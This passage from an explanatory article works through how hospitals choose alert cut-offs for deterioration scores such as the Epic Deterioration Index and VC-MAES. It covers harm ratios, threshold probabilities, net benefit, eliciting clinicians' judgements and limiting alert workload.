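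There are signs of such differences. Patients with chronic lung disease had higher EDI scores, but their rate of deterioration was not significantly higher. At a shared cut-off, they might receive more false alerts. Patients with metastatic cancer deteriorated more often, in 22 of 53 stays, but did not have higher scores, so a shared cut-off might miss more of them. Singh and colleagues report the same mismatch for white patients and for people with depression or rheumatoid arthritis and related diseases. Because they examined many characteristics, some of these patterns may be due to chance.

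### The patients between the cut-offs

Most patients fall between the two cut-offs, where Singh and colleagues consider the EDI of limited value. At 48 hours, about 236 of the 286 remaining patients had reached 37.9 or higher. In the whole study, only 54 patients reached 68.8, so at least 180 of the 286 were in between.

In the reconstructed counts, patients at or above 37.9 had a 21% risk of deteriorating later, compared with 19% for everyone still in hospital, so a clinician learns almost nothing from the fact that a patient has not qualified as low-risk. The 21% includes the sicker patients above 68.8, so the risk for patients between the two cut-offs may be even lower. Moving the cut-offs closer together would leave fewer patients without a label, but the high-risk group would contain more false alarms and the low-risk group more patients who deteriorate.

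A score that ranked patients better could shrink the middle group without this penalty. Michigan researchers later developed an open-source alternative, and Michigan Engineering's *Open-source patient model tops industry standard* (2022) reports that it outperformed the EDI by more than 21% at 12 other hospital centres. The alternative would need its own cut-offs, because 68.8 and 37.9 apply only to the EDI's scale.

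Even for the EDI, Singh and colleagues present their cut-offs as proposals and call for prospective tests in other hospitals. They studied a single academic centre, and they note that local patterns of testing, admission and transfer between hospitals helped determine which patients they saw. They also expect that the best values may differ for patients without COVID-19. Hospitals were already using very different EDI cut-offs in 2020, and cut-offs still vary. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a health system that sends a red alert when the score passes 60. Singh and colleagues also call for studies that attach a specific intervention to each cut-off and measure whether patients do better.

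## The value judgement inside a cut-off

The Michigan intensivists chose 68.8 after looking at curves of the EDI's accuracy, but the curves could not have made the choice for them. The argument has four steps:

1. No deterioration score separates patients perfectly, so lowering the cut-off to find more of those who deteriorate also flags more of those who stay well.
2. Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how much a missed patient loses and how much harm an unneeded assessment does.
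3. The plot is built from scores and outcomes, and neither contains those harms.
4. Someone therefore has to supply a judgement about the harms. Anyone who picks a cut-off without stating one has still acted as if they held one.

Clinicians can use the plot to rule out some cut-offs without any such judgement. In the ten-patient example, they have no reason to prefer 66 to 72, because the lower cut-off adds only a false alert. But a cut-off of 60 finds one more deteriorating patient than 72 and gives one more false alert, and the plot doesn't show whether finding that patient is worth the extra alert.

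Step 3 is the one people most often overlook. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) call it a myth that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients is 31%, where the model misses 12% of cancers and flags 15% of benign tumours. Choosing the threshold this way gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unneeded operation. Wynants and colleagues instead put the chance of severe illness or death at 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected one and 5% after an unneeded operation. On those estimates the threshold drops to 6%, where the model misses 2% of cancers and flags 39% of benign tumours. Other statistical rules, such as Youden's index, have their own built-in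 weightings.

### From harms to a threshold probability

Physicians had this problem long before hospitals had deterioration scores. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked when a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat, test or do neither. They derived two threshold probabilities of disease from the benefits and risks of the treatment and the reliability and risks of the test. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A ward alert fits this scheme fairly well. A rapid response team's assessment works like a test, so it is worth ordering at a lower risk of deterioration than a transfer to the ICU would be.

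Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the simplest version, with one action and no further test. For an alert, let p be the patient's risk of deteriorating. B is the benefit of assessing a patient who would deteriorate, compared with leaving that patient alone, and H is the harm of assessing a patient who would have stayed well. An assessment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

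p × B > (1 − p) × H.

The threshold probability, t, is the risk at which the two sides are equal and the clinician is indifferent between assessing and not assessing. Rearranging gives

t / (1 − t) = H / B, or t = H / (H + B).

H / B is the harm ratio. A clinician who would accept four unneeded assessments to find one deteriorating patient has a harm ratio of 1/4 and a t of 20%. One who would accept nine has a harm ratio of 1/9 and a t of 10%.

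Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula must be applied carefully when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as deterioration. Identifying a patient at risk helps only if the assessment changes what happens next. For these cases they divide the harm of acting by the share of events that acting prevents, with harm measured on a scale where the event counts as 1. Suppose a clinician considers an assessment one-hundredth as bad as a deterioration. If assessments prevent one deterioration in ten, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%. If they prevent one in 20, it is 20%, and if they prevent fewer than one in a hundred, no patient is at high enough risk to justify an assessment. Two intensivists with different thresholds may therefore agree about the harms but disagree about how well assessments prevent deterioration, which a trial could measure.

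### The net benefit of the Michigan cut-off

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold probability to judge whole models. They took the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment as a sign of how that patient weighs the two kinds of error. They then applied the same weight to a model's false positives:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

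where n is the number of patients. A decision curve plots net benefit against t, usually next to the results of treating everyone and of treating no one, which has a net benefit of zero. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the horizontal axis "preference", since a reader's position on it depends on what that reader values.

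Counts reconstructed from the Michigan study show 40 true positives and 14 false positives among 392 stays. At a t of 0.2, the 14 false positives cancel out 3.5 true positives, leaving 36.5, or 0.093 per patient. Assessing everyone would find all 103 patients who deteriorated, but the 289 unneeded assessments would cancel out about 72 of them, leaving 0.078 per patient. Using the cut-off is therefore better than assessing everyone at a t of 0.2, but clearly worse at a t of 0.1.

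| Threshold probability (t) | Unneeded assessments accepted per patient found | Net benefit of the 68.8 cut-off | Net benefit of assessing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.098 | 0.181 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.093 | 0.078 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 0.084 | −0.106 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.066 | −0.474 |

The two strategies do equally well at a t of about 19%, which is also the share of unflagged patients who deteriorated (63 of 338). The figures match because assessing everyone means adding those 338 patients to the 54 with an alert, which is worthwhile only if the 338 have an average risk above t. Allowing for sampling error, that average could be anywhere from 15% to 23%, so a clinician with a t of 20% can't be confident that the cut-off is the better option.

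At the other end, once t passes 74%, the harm from false positives outweighs the benefit from true positives, and the hospital would do better with no alert. Anyone with a t between 19% and 74% should therefore prefer 68.8 to both extremes. That range is so wide that the choice of 68.8 reveals very little about how the two intensivists weighed the harms. A single two-by-two table also cannot show whether some other cut-off has a higher net benefit than 68.8 over much of the range.

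Net benefit counts only the harms included in the ratio. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model that predicts death in neurocritical care, and its decision curve suggests a potential net benefit. Yet nearly 70% of the patients the model classed as high-risk at one cut-off survived to discharge, and a prediction of death could lead clinicians to give up on such patients too early. The decision curve doesn't account for that harm, and the paper warns against using the threshold to limit treatment.

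### Average risk above the cut-off and risk at the cut-off

For a clinician with a t of 20%, the choice of cut-off depends on the risk of the patients right next to it. Putting the cut-off where a threshold-performance plot shows a PPV of 20% would be a serious mistake, because the PPV is an average over everyone above the cut-off.

The following table uses 1,000 invented patients. Net benefit is in patients, so each false positive takes away a quarter of a true positive.

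| Score | Patients | Deteriorated | Risk within this band | PPV with the cut-off at the bottom of the band | Net benefit at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 15.0 |
| 70–79 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 62% | 26.3 |
| 60–69 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 46% | 32.5 |
| 50–59 | 100 | 14 | 14% | 30% | 25.0 |
| 40–49 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| Below 40 | 600 | 12 | 2% | 9% | −135.0 |

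Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 adds patients with a 30% risk, which is above t, so net benefit rises. Lowering it again to 50 adds 100 patients, of whom 14 deteriorate, or about six unneeded assessments for each patient found. The clinician was willing to accept only four, so net benefit falls. The best cut-off in the table is therefore 60, with a PPV of 46%.

At a cut-off of 40, the PPV is exactly 20% and the net benefit is zero. With any score, when the PPV equals t, the weighted false positives cancel out the true positives, and the alert is no better than having no alert. Anyone who thinks the alert is worth having at a given cut-off is therefore assuming that t is below the PPV at that cut-off.

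Gallo and colleagues report that Stanford's hospital set its EDI alert at 65 because a validation study had found that PPV and sensitivity were both 20% at that score. This reason is statistical, but the alert makes sense only for someone whose t is below 20%, meaning they would accept more than four unneeded meetings between nurse and physician for each patient found. That seems reasonable for a short conversation. The ceiling on t at Michigan was 74%, but it isn't directly comparable with Stanford's because Stanford looked for events 6 to 18 hours ahead, while the Michigan figure covers the rest of the stay.

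A badly placed cut-off harms the patients who fall between it and the right one. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* makes this point about memorable thresholds, such as the creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL used in two ICU severity scores. If the best cut-off in the invented example were 60 and a hospital chose 70 because it was easier to remember, the 50 patients with scores in the sixties would miss a worthwhile assessment.

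### Finding t on an uncalibrated score

Singh and colleagues found that the EDI overpredicts risk when its score is read as a probability. If a team agreed on a risk threshold (t) of 20% and set the alert to fire at a score of 20, the alert would probably flag many patients whose risk is well below 20%.

Wynants and colleagues note that the harms alone determine the threshold only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Otherwise the prevalence and the model's sensitivity and specificity matter too. A hospital with a miscalibrated model can use its own records to find the score at which the observed risk is about t. Or it can calculate net benefit at every cut-off from the observed true and false positives and choose the cut-off where it is highest, which works even if the scores can't be read as probabilities. Both methods need enough patients near the cut-off to give a stable answer.

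A threshold can also be far too high on a well-calibrated score. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert with a fixed threshold of 0.72 on a calibrated score that predicts deterioration within 12 hours. Deterioration followed only 4.4% of time windows, so hardly any patient had a risk as high as 72%. Of 160,748 windows, 621 reached the threshold, and the alert caught 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. The developers replaced 0.72 with 0.153, the value that maximised a statistic combining PPV and sensitivity. The alert now fires more often, but that statistic doesn't include anyone's view of the harms either.

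The time window also has to match. A clinician who would assess a patient with a 20% risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours may see no reason to do so if the 20% risk is spread over the next ten days.

### Asking clinicians for the judgement

The most direct approach is to ask clinicians how many unneeded assessments they would accept to find one deteriorating patient. Wynants and colleagues recommend asking for the lowest and highest sensible answers, since a range is enough to evaluate a model. In their cancer example, accepting 16 unneeded operations for each cancer found gives a threshold of 1/17, or 6%. A more cautious person might go down to 1%. For severe illness, Wynants and colleagues think the upper limit will rarely exceed 50%.

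How many unneeded actions clinicians will accept depends heavily on what the action involves. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests* considers thresholds from 0.1% to 1% for blood tests around hip and knee replacements. At 0.1%, a clinician accepts up to 999 patients having unneeded tests for each one who needs a transfusion, a ratio nobody would accept for ICU transfers.

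A rapid response team may find it more natural to be asked for a tolerable number needed to evaluate, the measure Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend for describing the burden of a score. In principle, an answer of five means accepting four unneeded assessments for each patient found. But "five assessments per patient found" could mean the average over all alerts or the rate among the extra patients flagged when the cut-off is lowered. In the invented example, the first reading leads to a cut-off of 40, which does no good, and the second leads to 60. It would be safer to ask, "If we lowered the cut-off, how many extra visits would you make for each extra patient found?" Clinicians may also answer with the number of visits their team has the staff to make, which would change if the hospital hired more nurses.

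*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) derives the threshold from the physician's regret instead. The physician rates, on two scales from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a needed treatment and giving an unneeded one. Ratings of 60 and 30 mean that they would regret the omission twice as much, so the threshold t is 1/3. The paper shows that this approach leads to the same net benefit formula as Vickers and Elkin's.

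They illustrate it with two hypothetical physicians deciding about prostate biopsies. One answers 50 and 10, for a threshold t of about 17%, and the other answers 70 and 60, for a t of 46%. In the study data, a prediction model was the best guide for thresholds from 8% to about 42%, so the first physician should use the model and the second should biopsy nobody. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* puts the scales into a web tool for hospice decisions, with separate questions for patients and physicians and a summary for the person to confirm.

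Rating regret on two scales takes less time than the standard methods of decision analysis, which ask people to choose between gambles or to trade years of life for better health. But regret is not quite the same as harm, because a physician may dread missing a patient partly for fear of blame. A cut-off based on that rating would protect the physician as well as the patient.

A hospital needs one cut-off for many clinicians, so it also has to combine their answers. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) adapted the nominal group technique, a formal consensus method in which participants typically give their own judgements before the group discusses them. They did so because few existing methods give satisfactory results or are widely used. Unlike the informal consultation at Michigan, collecting individual answers first leaves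 a record of how much people disagreed before they reached agreement. The group may still settle on a poor answer, and a senior intensivist may still sway the discussion.

### Copying what clinicians already do

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Prediction*, Buch, Zhong and colleagues (2021) took a cut-off from physicians' past decisions, without asking clinicians anything. The cut-off was for CO-RISK, a score they built for patients arriving at emergency departments with suspected COVID-19. The data came from five Boston-area hospitals, three of which, with 4,103 patients, served as the test group. They treated each decision to send a patient to the ICU as a prediction and counted it as correct if the patient was on a ventilator within 72 hours. By this standard, the physicians had a sensitivity of 67.2% and a specificity of 96.6%. The team then picked the point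 on CO-RISK's ROC curve closest to the physicians' result.

The percentages match the published patient counts if the comparison covered the whole test group. In that case, 186 patients went onto a ventilator within 72 hours, and the physicians had sent 125 of them to the ICU and 61 elsewhere. They had also sent 133 patients to the ICU who did not need a ventilator in that time. When the cut-off was set to match the physicians' sensitivity, CO-RISK had a specificity of 95.3%, or about 184 false positives, 51 more than the physicians. The abstract calls the score's performance superior to that of physicians and the limitations section calls it similar, but the physicians did slightly better on this comparison.

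The standard also counts some reasonable ICU admissions as mistakes by the physicians. Some patients need intensive care for reasons other than their breathing, and others may have avoided a ventilator because they were in the ICU. Buch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for unmeasured influences on the physicians' decisions.

Choosing the closest point on the ROC curve involves a value judgement, because it treats a percentage point of sensitivity as equal to a percentage point of specificity. In this test group, a percentage point of sensitivity represented about two patients, while a percentage point of specificity represented about 39.

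Developers can copy an existing rule in the same way. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* maps a new score onto NEWS2, the updated version of NEWS, by matching the two scores' accuracy, and sets the new score's amber alert a step above the NEWS2 level for an emergency response. Staff who know NEWS2 will find the new alerts familiar. But the new score also keeps part of NEWS2's balance between missed patients and false alerts, whether or not that balance suits the hospital.

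### How far clinicians disagree

Evidence from other fields suggests that clinicians' thresholds differ enough that it matters whom a hospital asks. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* describes an experiment with simulated cases of ocular hypertension (raised pressure in the eye). Because the researchers could estimate the risk in each case objectively, they could work out each physician's threshold from treatment recommendations alone. Physicians were most likely to recommend treatment at a level of risk that expert opinion or formal analysis supported, but some recommended it in most cases and others in almost none.

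Better data would not remove all of this variation. *Variability of physicians’ thresholds for neuroimaging in children with recurrent headache* points out that even a formal decision analysis requires someone to decide which outcomes to include and how to count costs.

None of this evidence is about intensivists and deterioration scores. Intensivists may agree with each other more than eye specialists do, because colleagues in one ICU see the results of each other's decisions, or less, because they may be used to working with different numbers of beds.

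Disagreement between clinicians also matters more at some thresholds than at others. Two Michigan clinicians with thresholds of 30% and 60% would both prefer an alert at 68.8 to assessing everyone or no one, though each might prefer a different cut-off. If their thresholds were 10% and 30%, the clinician at 10% would want to assess everyone, while the one at 30% would want the alert.

### Unstable answers and inherited errors

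One objection to harm ratios is that they are too unstable to base a cut-off on. On the regret scales, answers of 50 and 10 give a threshold of 17%, while 50 and 15 give 23%. Hardly anyone can tell a regret of 10 from one of 15, yet at Michigan that difference is enough to change the preferred strategy. The method of setting a threshold also matters. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism* compares five ways of deciding which hospital patients should receive treatment to prevent blood clots. The resulting thresholds differed more than tenfold, and the share of patients classed as high-risk differed more than a hundredfold. Tsalatsanis and colleagues concede that nobody has shown any one technique for eliciting preferences to be better than the others.

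This is a good reason to distrust a single precise figure, but not to leave out the harm ratio, because a cut-off chosen by eye depends on the same unstable judgement and nobody can see or check it. It is better to ask for a range and calculate net benefit across it. If one cut-off does well from 10% to 40%, the team doesn't need to know whether t is 17% or 23%. This approach fails when many patients have risks close to the threshold, as in the blood-clot study, where small shifts in the threshold greatly changed the number of patients classed as high-risk. The team then has to debate the harms, and should record that its cut-off rests on a contested judgement.

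Copying clinicians' behaviour avoids hypothetical questions and draws on decisions they made when real patients were at stake, but it also preserves their errors. A CO-RISK cut-off matched to the physicians' sensitivity will miss a third of the patients who soon need a ventilator, although nobody decided that this was acceptable. *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds and Its Application* (1992), a study of exercise tests for heart disease, concluded that factors other than the probability of disease may affect physicians' diagnostic decisions. In an ICU, one such factor could be whether a bed is free.

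Past behaviour may also reflect an earlier cut-off. In the blood-clot study, physicians who used a risk calculator as directed behaved as if their threshold was 0.55%, close to the 0.75% at which the calculator labelled patients high-risk. Physicians gave preventive treatment to 48% of patients when they used the calculator as directed and to 76% when they did not use it. A hospital that based its threshold on decisions made with the calculator would partly be copying the calculator's cut-off.

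The objection is weaker against the eye-pressure study's method than against CO-RISK. A physician can miss a patient because they misjudged the risk or because they judged it correctly and thought it too low to act on. Matching physicians' sensitivity and specificity reproduces both kinds of miss. When researchers know the risk in each case, they can estimate the threshold separately and apply it to a score that may rank patients better than the physicians did. A hospital could do something similar by showing its intensivists past cases with the later course removed and asking which patients they would have gone to see. Their answers would still reflect habit, so the team would need to show them the t their choices implied and ask whether they stood by it.

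## Workload as a limit on the cut-off

Clinicians may agree on how many unneeded assessments they would accept to find one deteriorating patient, but someone still has to carry out those assessments. The number of alerts a cut-off produces is

alerts = patients who deteriorate × sensitivity / PPV.

A threshold-performance plot shows sensitivity and PPV but not how many patients deteriorate each day, so clinicians can't work out the workload from the curves alone. In the invented group of 200 stays, 20 patients deteriorated, so a cut-off with a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 40% gives 20 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 30 alerts. At Michigan, about 54 stays reached the cut-off of 68.8 in 73 days of admissions. One alert per stay would have meant about five alerts a week for the COVID-19 patients alone.

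### What the statistical rules leave out

Researchers often pick a cut-off with a formula. Three are common:

- Youden's index is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The rule picks the cut-off where the index is highest.
- The distance rule, which *ChatGPT-Enhanced ROC Analysis (CERA)* calls a simple heuristic, picks the point on the ROC curve closest to the top-left corner, where sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. It minimises (1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)².
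- The F1 score is 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity), and the rule again picks the highest value.

All three rules choose a cut-off of 60 in the ten-patient example, where four patients deteriorated, but they can disagree widely when deterioration is rare. Youden's index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. If 2% of patients deteriorate, 49 stay well for each one who deteriorates, so maximising the index means accepting up to 49 false alerts to find one more patient who will deteriorate. In effect, this flags everyone whose risk is above the hospital's average. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* objects that this hidden harm ratio changes with prevalence, so hospitals using the same rule can weigh harms differently without anyone having chosen to.

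The F1 score leaves out patients who stay well without an alert, so even a large number of them cannot offset many false alerts. Choosing the cut-off with the highest F1 therefore tends to give a high cut-off when the outcome is rare. Youden's index leaves out two considerations that, according to *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Youden warned about: missed cases matter most when delay changes the course of a disease, and false positives use up resources.

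None of the formulas includes the number of patients or staff. If a hospital doubled in size and kept the same mix of patients, the number of alerts would double, but all three rules would give the same cut-offs.

### Four rules at one Korean hospital

*Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules with one based on workload. The study tested VC-MAES (VitalCare-Major Adverse Event Score), a deep learning model that rates a ward patient's risk of deterioration over the next six hours on a scale of 0 to 100. At least six of the twelve authors work for AITRICS, a company that helped develop the score. The data came from 48,790 admissions to Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea from March 2020 to December 2022. In 706 of these admissions, the patient had a cardiac arrest or an unplanned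 transfer to the ICU.

Any day on which a patient's score exceeded the cut-off counted as one alarm, however often the score crossed it.

| Rule | Cut-off | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Sensitivity | PPV | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the ROC corner | 14 | 21.1 | 79.7% | 1.1% | 258 minutes |
| Youden's index | 15 | 19.2 | 78.3% | 1.2% | 255 minutes |
| Workload | 29 | 6.4 | 58.5% | 2.9% | 219 minutes |
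| F1 score | 60 | 0.7 | 19.4% | 13.6% | 147 minutes |

If ward patients filled all 708 beds at Yongin Severance, staff would receive about 136 alarms a day with the Youden's index cut-off, 45 with the workload-based cut-off and five with the F1 cut-off. The workload-based cut-off produces a third as many alarms as Youden's index, but its sensitivity is 20 percentage points lower and it provides 36 minutes less warning.

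Jang and colleagues calculated their low PPVs over about three million time points, not over patient-days. A PPV of 2.9% therefore doesn't mean that staff would visit 34 patients to find one who deteriorates. The sensitivity of 58.5% is likewise a share of the time points before an event, not of the patients who had one. A team can't work out from either figure how many alarms it would answer for each deteriorating patient found. The hospital was also using VC-MAES routinely during the study, so the score may have influenced some of the ICU transfers it was supposed to predict.

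A bigger weakness is the source of the workload limit. Jang and colleagues aimed for 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, based on three earlier publications, one of which studied alarms from bedside monitors in intensive care. They don't report asking the nurses and doctors at Yongin how many alarms they could answer. The range was also wide enough to include every cut-off from 23 to 39, with sensitivity falling from 67% to 44%. The team chose 29 by looking for a specificity near the middle of the range and then for the highest sensitivity. Staff who could manage ten alarms per 100 patient-days might have preferred 23 for its higher sensitivity.

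A better score finds more patients for the same amount of work. At a cut-off of 7, NEWS produced 6.3 alarms per 100 patient-days, almost the same as VC-MAES at a cut-off of 29, but had a sensitivity of only 38%. The results for the two scores come from different sets of time points, because NEWS needs inputs that are not always available. When Jang and colleagues used only the time points where they could calculate both scores, sensitivity was 52% for VC-MAES and 23% for NEWS. VC-MAES also produced more alarms (9.7 against 7.1), which accounts for part of its lead.

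### Showing clinicians the workload at SickKids

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that involves the staff, from PREDICT, a programme at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto that builds prediction models from health records. Each project needs a clinician to champion it, a steering group from several professions, and a reason to think that knowing a patient's risk would change that patient's care. After training a model on past records, data scientists show the clinical team what several cut-offs would have meant in practice.

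The published example is a hypothetical project with 930 cases over ten months. Its cut-offs are predicted probabilities, chosen in one column by Youden's index and in the other two to give a set number of alerts per true positive, also called the number needed to evaluate.

| | Youden's index | Two alerts per true positive | Three alerts per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.192 | 0.586 | 0.182 |
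| Alerts in ten months | 494 | 72 | 520 |
| True positives | 154 | 39 | 162 |
| Missed | 51 | 166 | 43 |
| PPV | 31% | 54% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 19% | 79% |

The choice of cut-off depends on what staff will do after an alert. Suppose the model predicts death and each alert recommends a consultation with a palliative care specialist. If specialists are scarce, Yan and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 0.586, which produces about seven alerts a month but misses four patients in five. If the patient's own team reviews each alert first and calls the specialist only for patients who need more support, the hospital could use 0.192. This cut-off finds 75% of the patients, but the team would have to review about 49 alerts a month. If the team can't review that many, Yan and colleagues advise choosing another cut-off, because alerts don't help patients when no one responds to them.

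Showing alert counts next to missed patients is clearly better than showing accuracy alone, but this table gives the team only two real options, because the cut-offs 0.192 and 0.182 are practically the same. A team that could handle 20 alerts a month would have no option between seven and 49. It would also help to show how many extra alerts it takes to find each extra patient. Lowering the cut-off from 0.586 to 0.192 adds 422 alerts and finds 115 more patients, or 3.7 alerts for each.

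SickKids chooses cut-offs on one set of records and tests them on another, which gives a fairer estimate than Michigan's use of the same patients for both. The cut-offs chosen to give two and three alerts per true positive gave 1.8 and 3.2 on the second set.

After the team approves a cut-off, the model goes through a silent trial, in which it runs on live data but the staff treating patients don't see its output. The trial lasts longer if the outcome is rare or the model predicts far ahead. It ends when the clinical team judges that the model is accurate and useful enough. During the trial, the team can also count the alerts per month, including those caused by late or missing data, before anyone has to answer them.

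Once the model is in use, software compares the past month's inputs and predictions with the development data every night. The programme also tracks PPV and sensitivity, and clinicians can name a level below which the model needs adjusting. Both measures become harder to interpret once staff act on alerts and prevent some of the outcomes. The number of alerts doesn't have this problem, so a team can always compare it with the number they agreed to answer.

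### When alerts exceed the team's capacity

If alerts keep coming faster than staff can answer them, staff start to ignore them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track ward patients continuously, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mostly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four a mixture. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled deterioration, and in some studies they deliberately switched alarms off. Wearable monitors can trigger alerts far more often than a deterioration score does, so the problem may be milder with the EDI. But the sensitivity on a threshold-performance plot matches the share of deteriorating patients that staff reach only if they answer every alert. If they answered half the alerts from a cut-off with 80% sensitivity, they would reach about 40% of deteriorating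 patients. If they answered nine in ten alerts from a cut-off with 60% sensitivity, they would reach 54%.

A team can get too many alerts even if it never tires of them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models this with 100 people and a service that can see 20 of them. In a ward version of their example, a flagged patient has a 60% chance of being due a check, and an unflagged patient has a 10% chance, perhaps because a nurse is worried. If more than 20 patients are due a check, staff see 20 of them in random order. For simplicity, the patients' chances of needing treatment range evenly from 0 to 100%, and the score ranks them perfectly. The last column and the bottom row of this table follow from those assumptions.

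| Share of patients flagged | Flagged patients due a check | Unflagged patients due a check | Checks carried out | Checked patients who need treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 18 | 7 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 24 | 6 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 20 | 10.0 |

Staff can check only 20 patients, so flagging 10% of patients leaves five checks unused. Flagging 30% is slightly better than flagging 20%, even with the same number of checks, because more of the 20 patients staff see are then flagged ones. Lowering the cut-off further gives more of the checks to lower-risk patients instead of higher-risk ones, so the team finds fewer patients who need treatment. Flagging everyone is no better than choosing 20 patients at random.

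Chan and colleagues then simulated an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals were considering Epic's sepsis score for this alert. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients in an eight-hour shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. Success means that a patient who needs sepsis treatment starts it within the shift. By the model's formula, the best cut-off flags the 16 highest-scoring patients if the assistant can make up to 28 checks, and the top 80 if there is time for 60.

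A cut-off that always flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients found up to 40% fewer of them in time than the best cut-off for the assistant's capacity. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* similarly recommends that a hospital recalculate its best cut-off for different numbers of beds and staff.

The 40% comes from a simulation. The 10% and 60% chances of a check came from a discussion with a clinician at the hospitals, not from measurements. The loss also depends heavily on the order in which the assistant sees patients. In the general model, if staff always see the highest scores first, flagging everyone can be the best policy, because low-risk patients never get ahead of high-risk ones. Yet Chan and colleagues report losses of up to 50% for the fixed cut-offs in the sepsis simulation even when the highest scores are seen first, which is hard to reconcile with the general model.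 A hospital with too many alerts should at least try sorting them by score before it raises the cut-off.

The model also counts only the patients found and includes no harm from unneeded checks, so its cut-off falls whenever the assistant has time to spare. A clinician using a harm ratio would stop lowering the cut-off sooner. In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the best cut-off for a threshold probability of 20% was 60, and it would still be 60 if the hospital doubled its staff. A heavy workload can justify a higher cut-off than the harms alone would suggest, but spare time doesn't justify a lower one.

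### Agreeing on an alert budget first

Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose that a clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. Developers would then look for the highest sensitivity within that budget instead of picking a point from an ROC curve afterwards. They propose this for a new kind of score that compares clinicians' notes with monitor readings and laboratory results, but the arithmetic applies to any alert.

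Their example is a 20-bed ICU where software calculates the score six times a day for each bed, or 120 times a day in total. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a PPV of 20%, about five of the six would require no action. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day and need at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger an alert, and the PPV must be at least 33%.

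The example leaves out the useful alerts that the unit would lose under the tighter limit. Six alerts a day with a PPV of 20% include 1.2 useful ones, while two alerts with a PPV of 33% include only 0.67. The unit would therefore have four fewer interruptions a day but lose nearly half of its useful alerts. To keep all 1.2, the PPV at the higher cut-off would have to reach 60%. A team should see the number of useful alerts as well as the total before it agrees to a limit, or it may ask for fewer alerts without realising how many patients the system will miss.

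*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* expresses the trade-off as numbers of events and alarms, which nurses can weigh without knowing what an F1 score is. An extra rule would also trigger an alert whenever any single vital sign was extremely abnormal. Over ten days on a 24-bed geriatric ward, this rule would detect about one more event and cause about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

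Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that two alerts a day and a PPV of 33% are illustrations, not recommendations. They expect alert budgets to vary with staffing, the urgency of the event and whether an alert interrupts someone, and to change with experience. Nobody has yet tested their proposal, but hospitals already revise alert thresholds with workload in mind. In *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings*, cancer teams set thresholds for symptoms that patients reported from home, and used a dashboard to review the number of alerts. Many alerts were for normal pain on the day after surgery, so the teams stopped certain questions from triggering alerts for the first two to three days.

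Agreeing on the budget early makes it harder for a developer to later choose a cut-off that makes the score look good and persuade staff to accept it. But staff who have never used the score can only guess how much work an alert will cause. It would be sensible to set a provisional budget before training and revise it after the silent trial.

### Suppressing repeats and adding tiers

A hospital can often reduce the workload without moving the cut-off, because many alerts repeat something the staff already know. NEWS2 can trigger repeatedly for a patient whose breathing rate is always high, even when their condition hasn't changed. The EDI fluctuates, so it could also trigger repeatedly for a patient whose score is near the cut-off.

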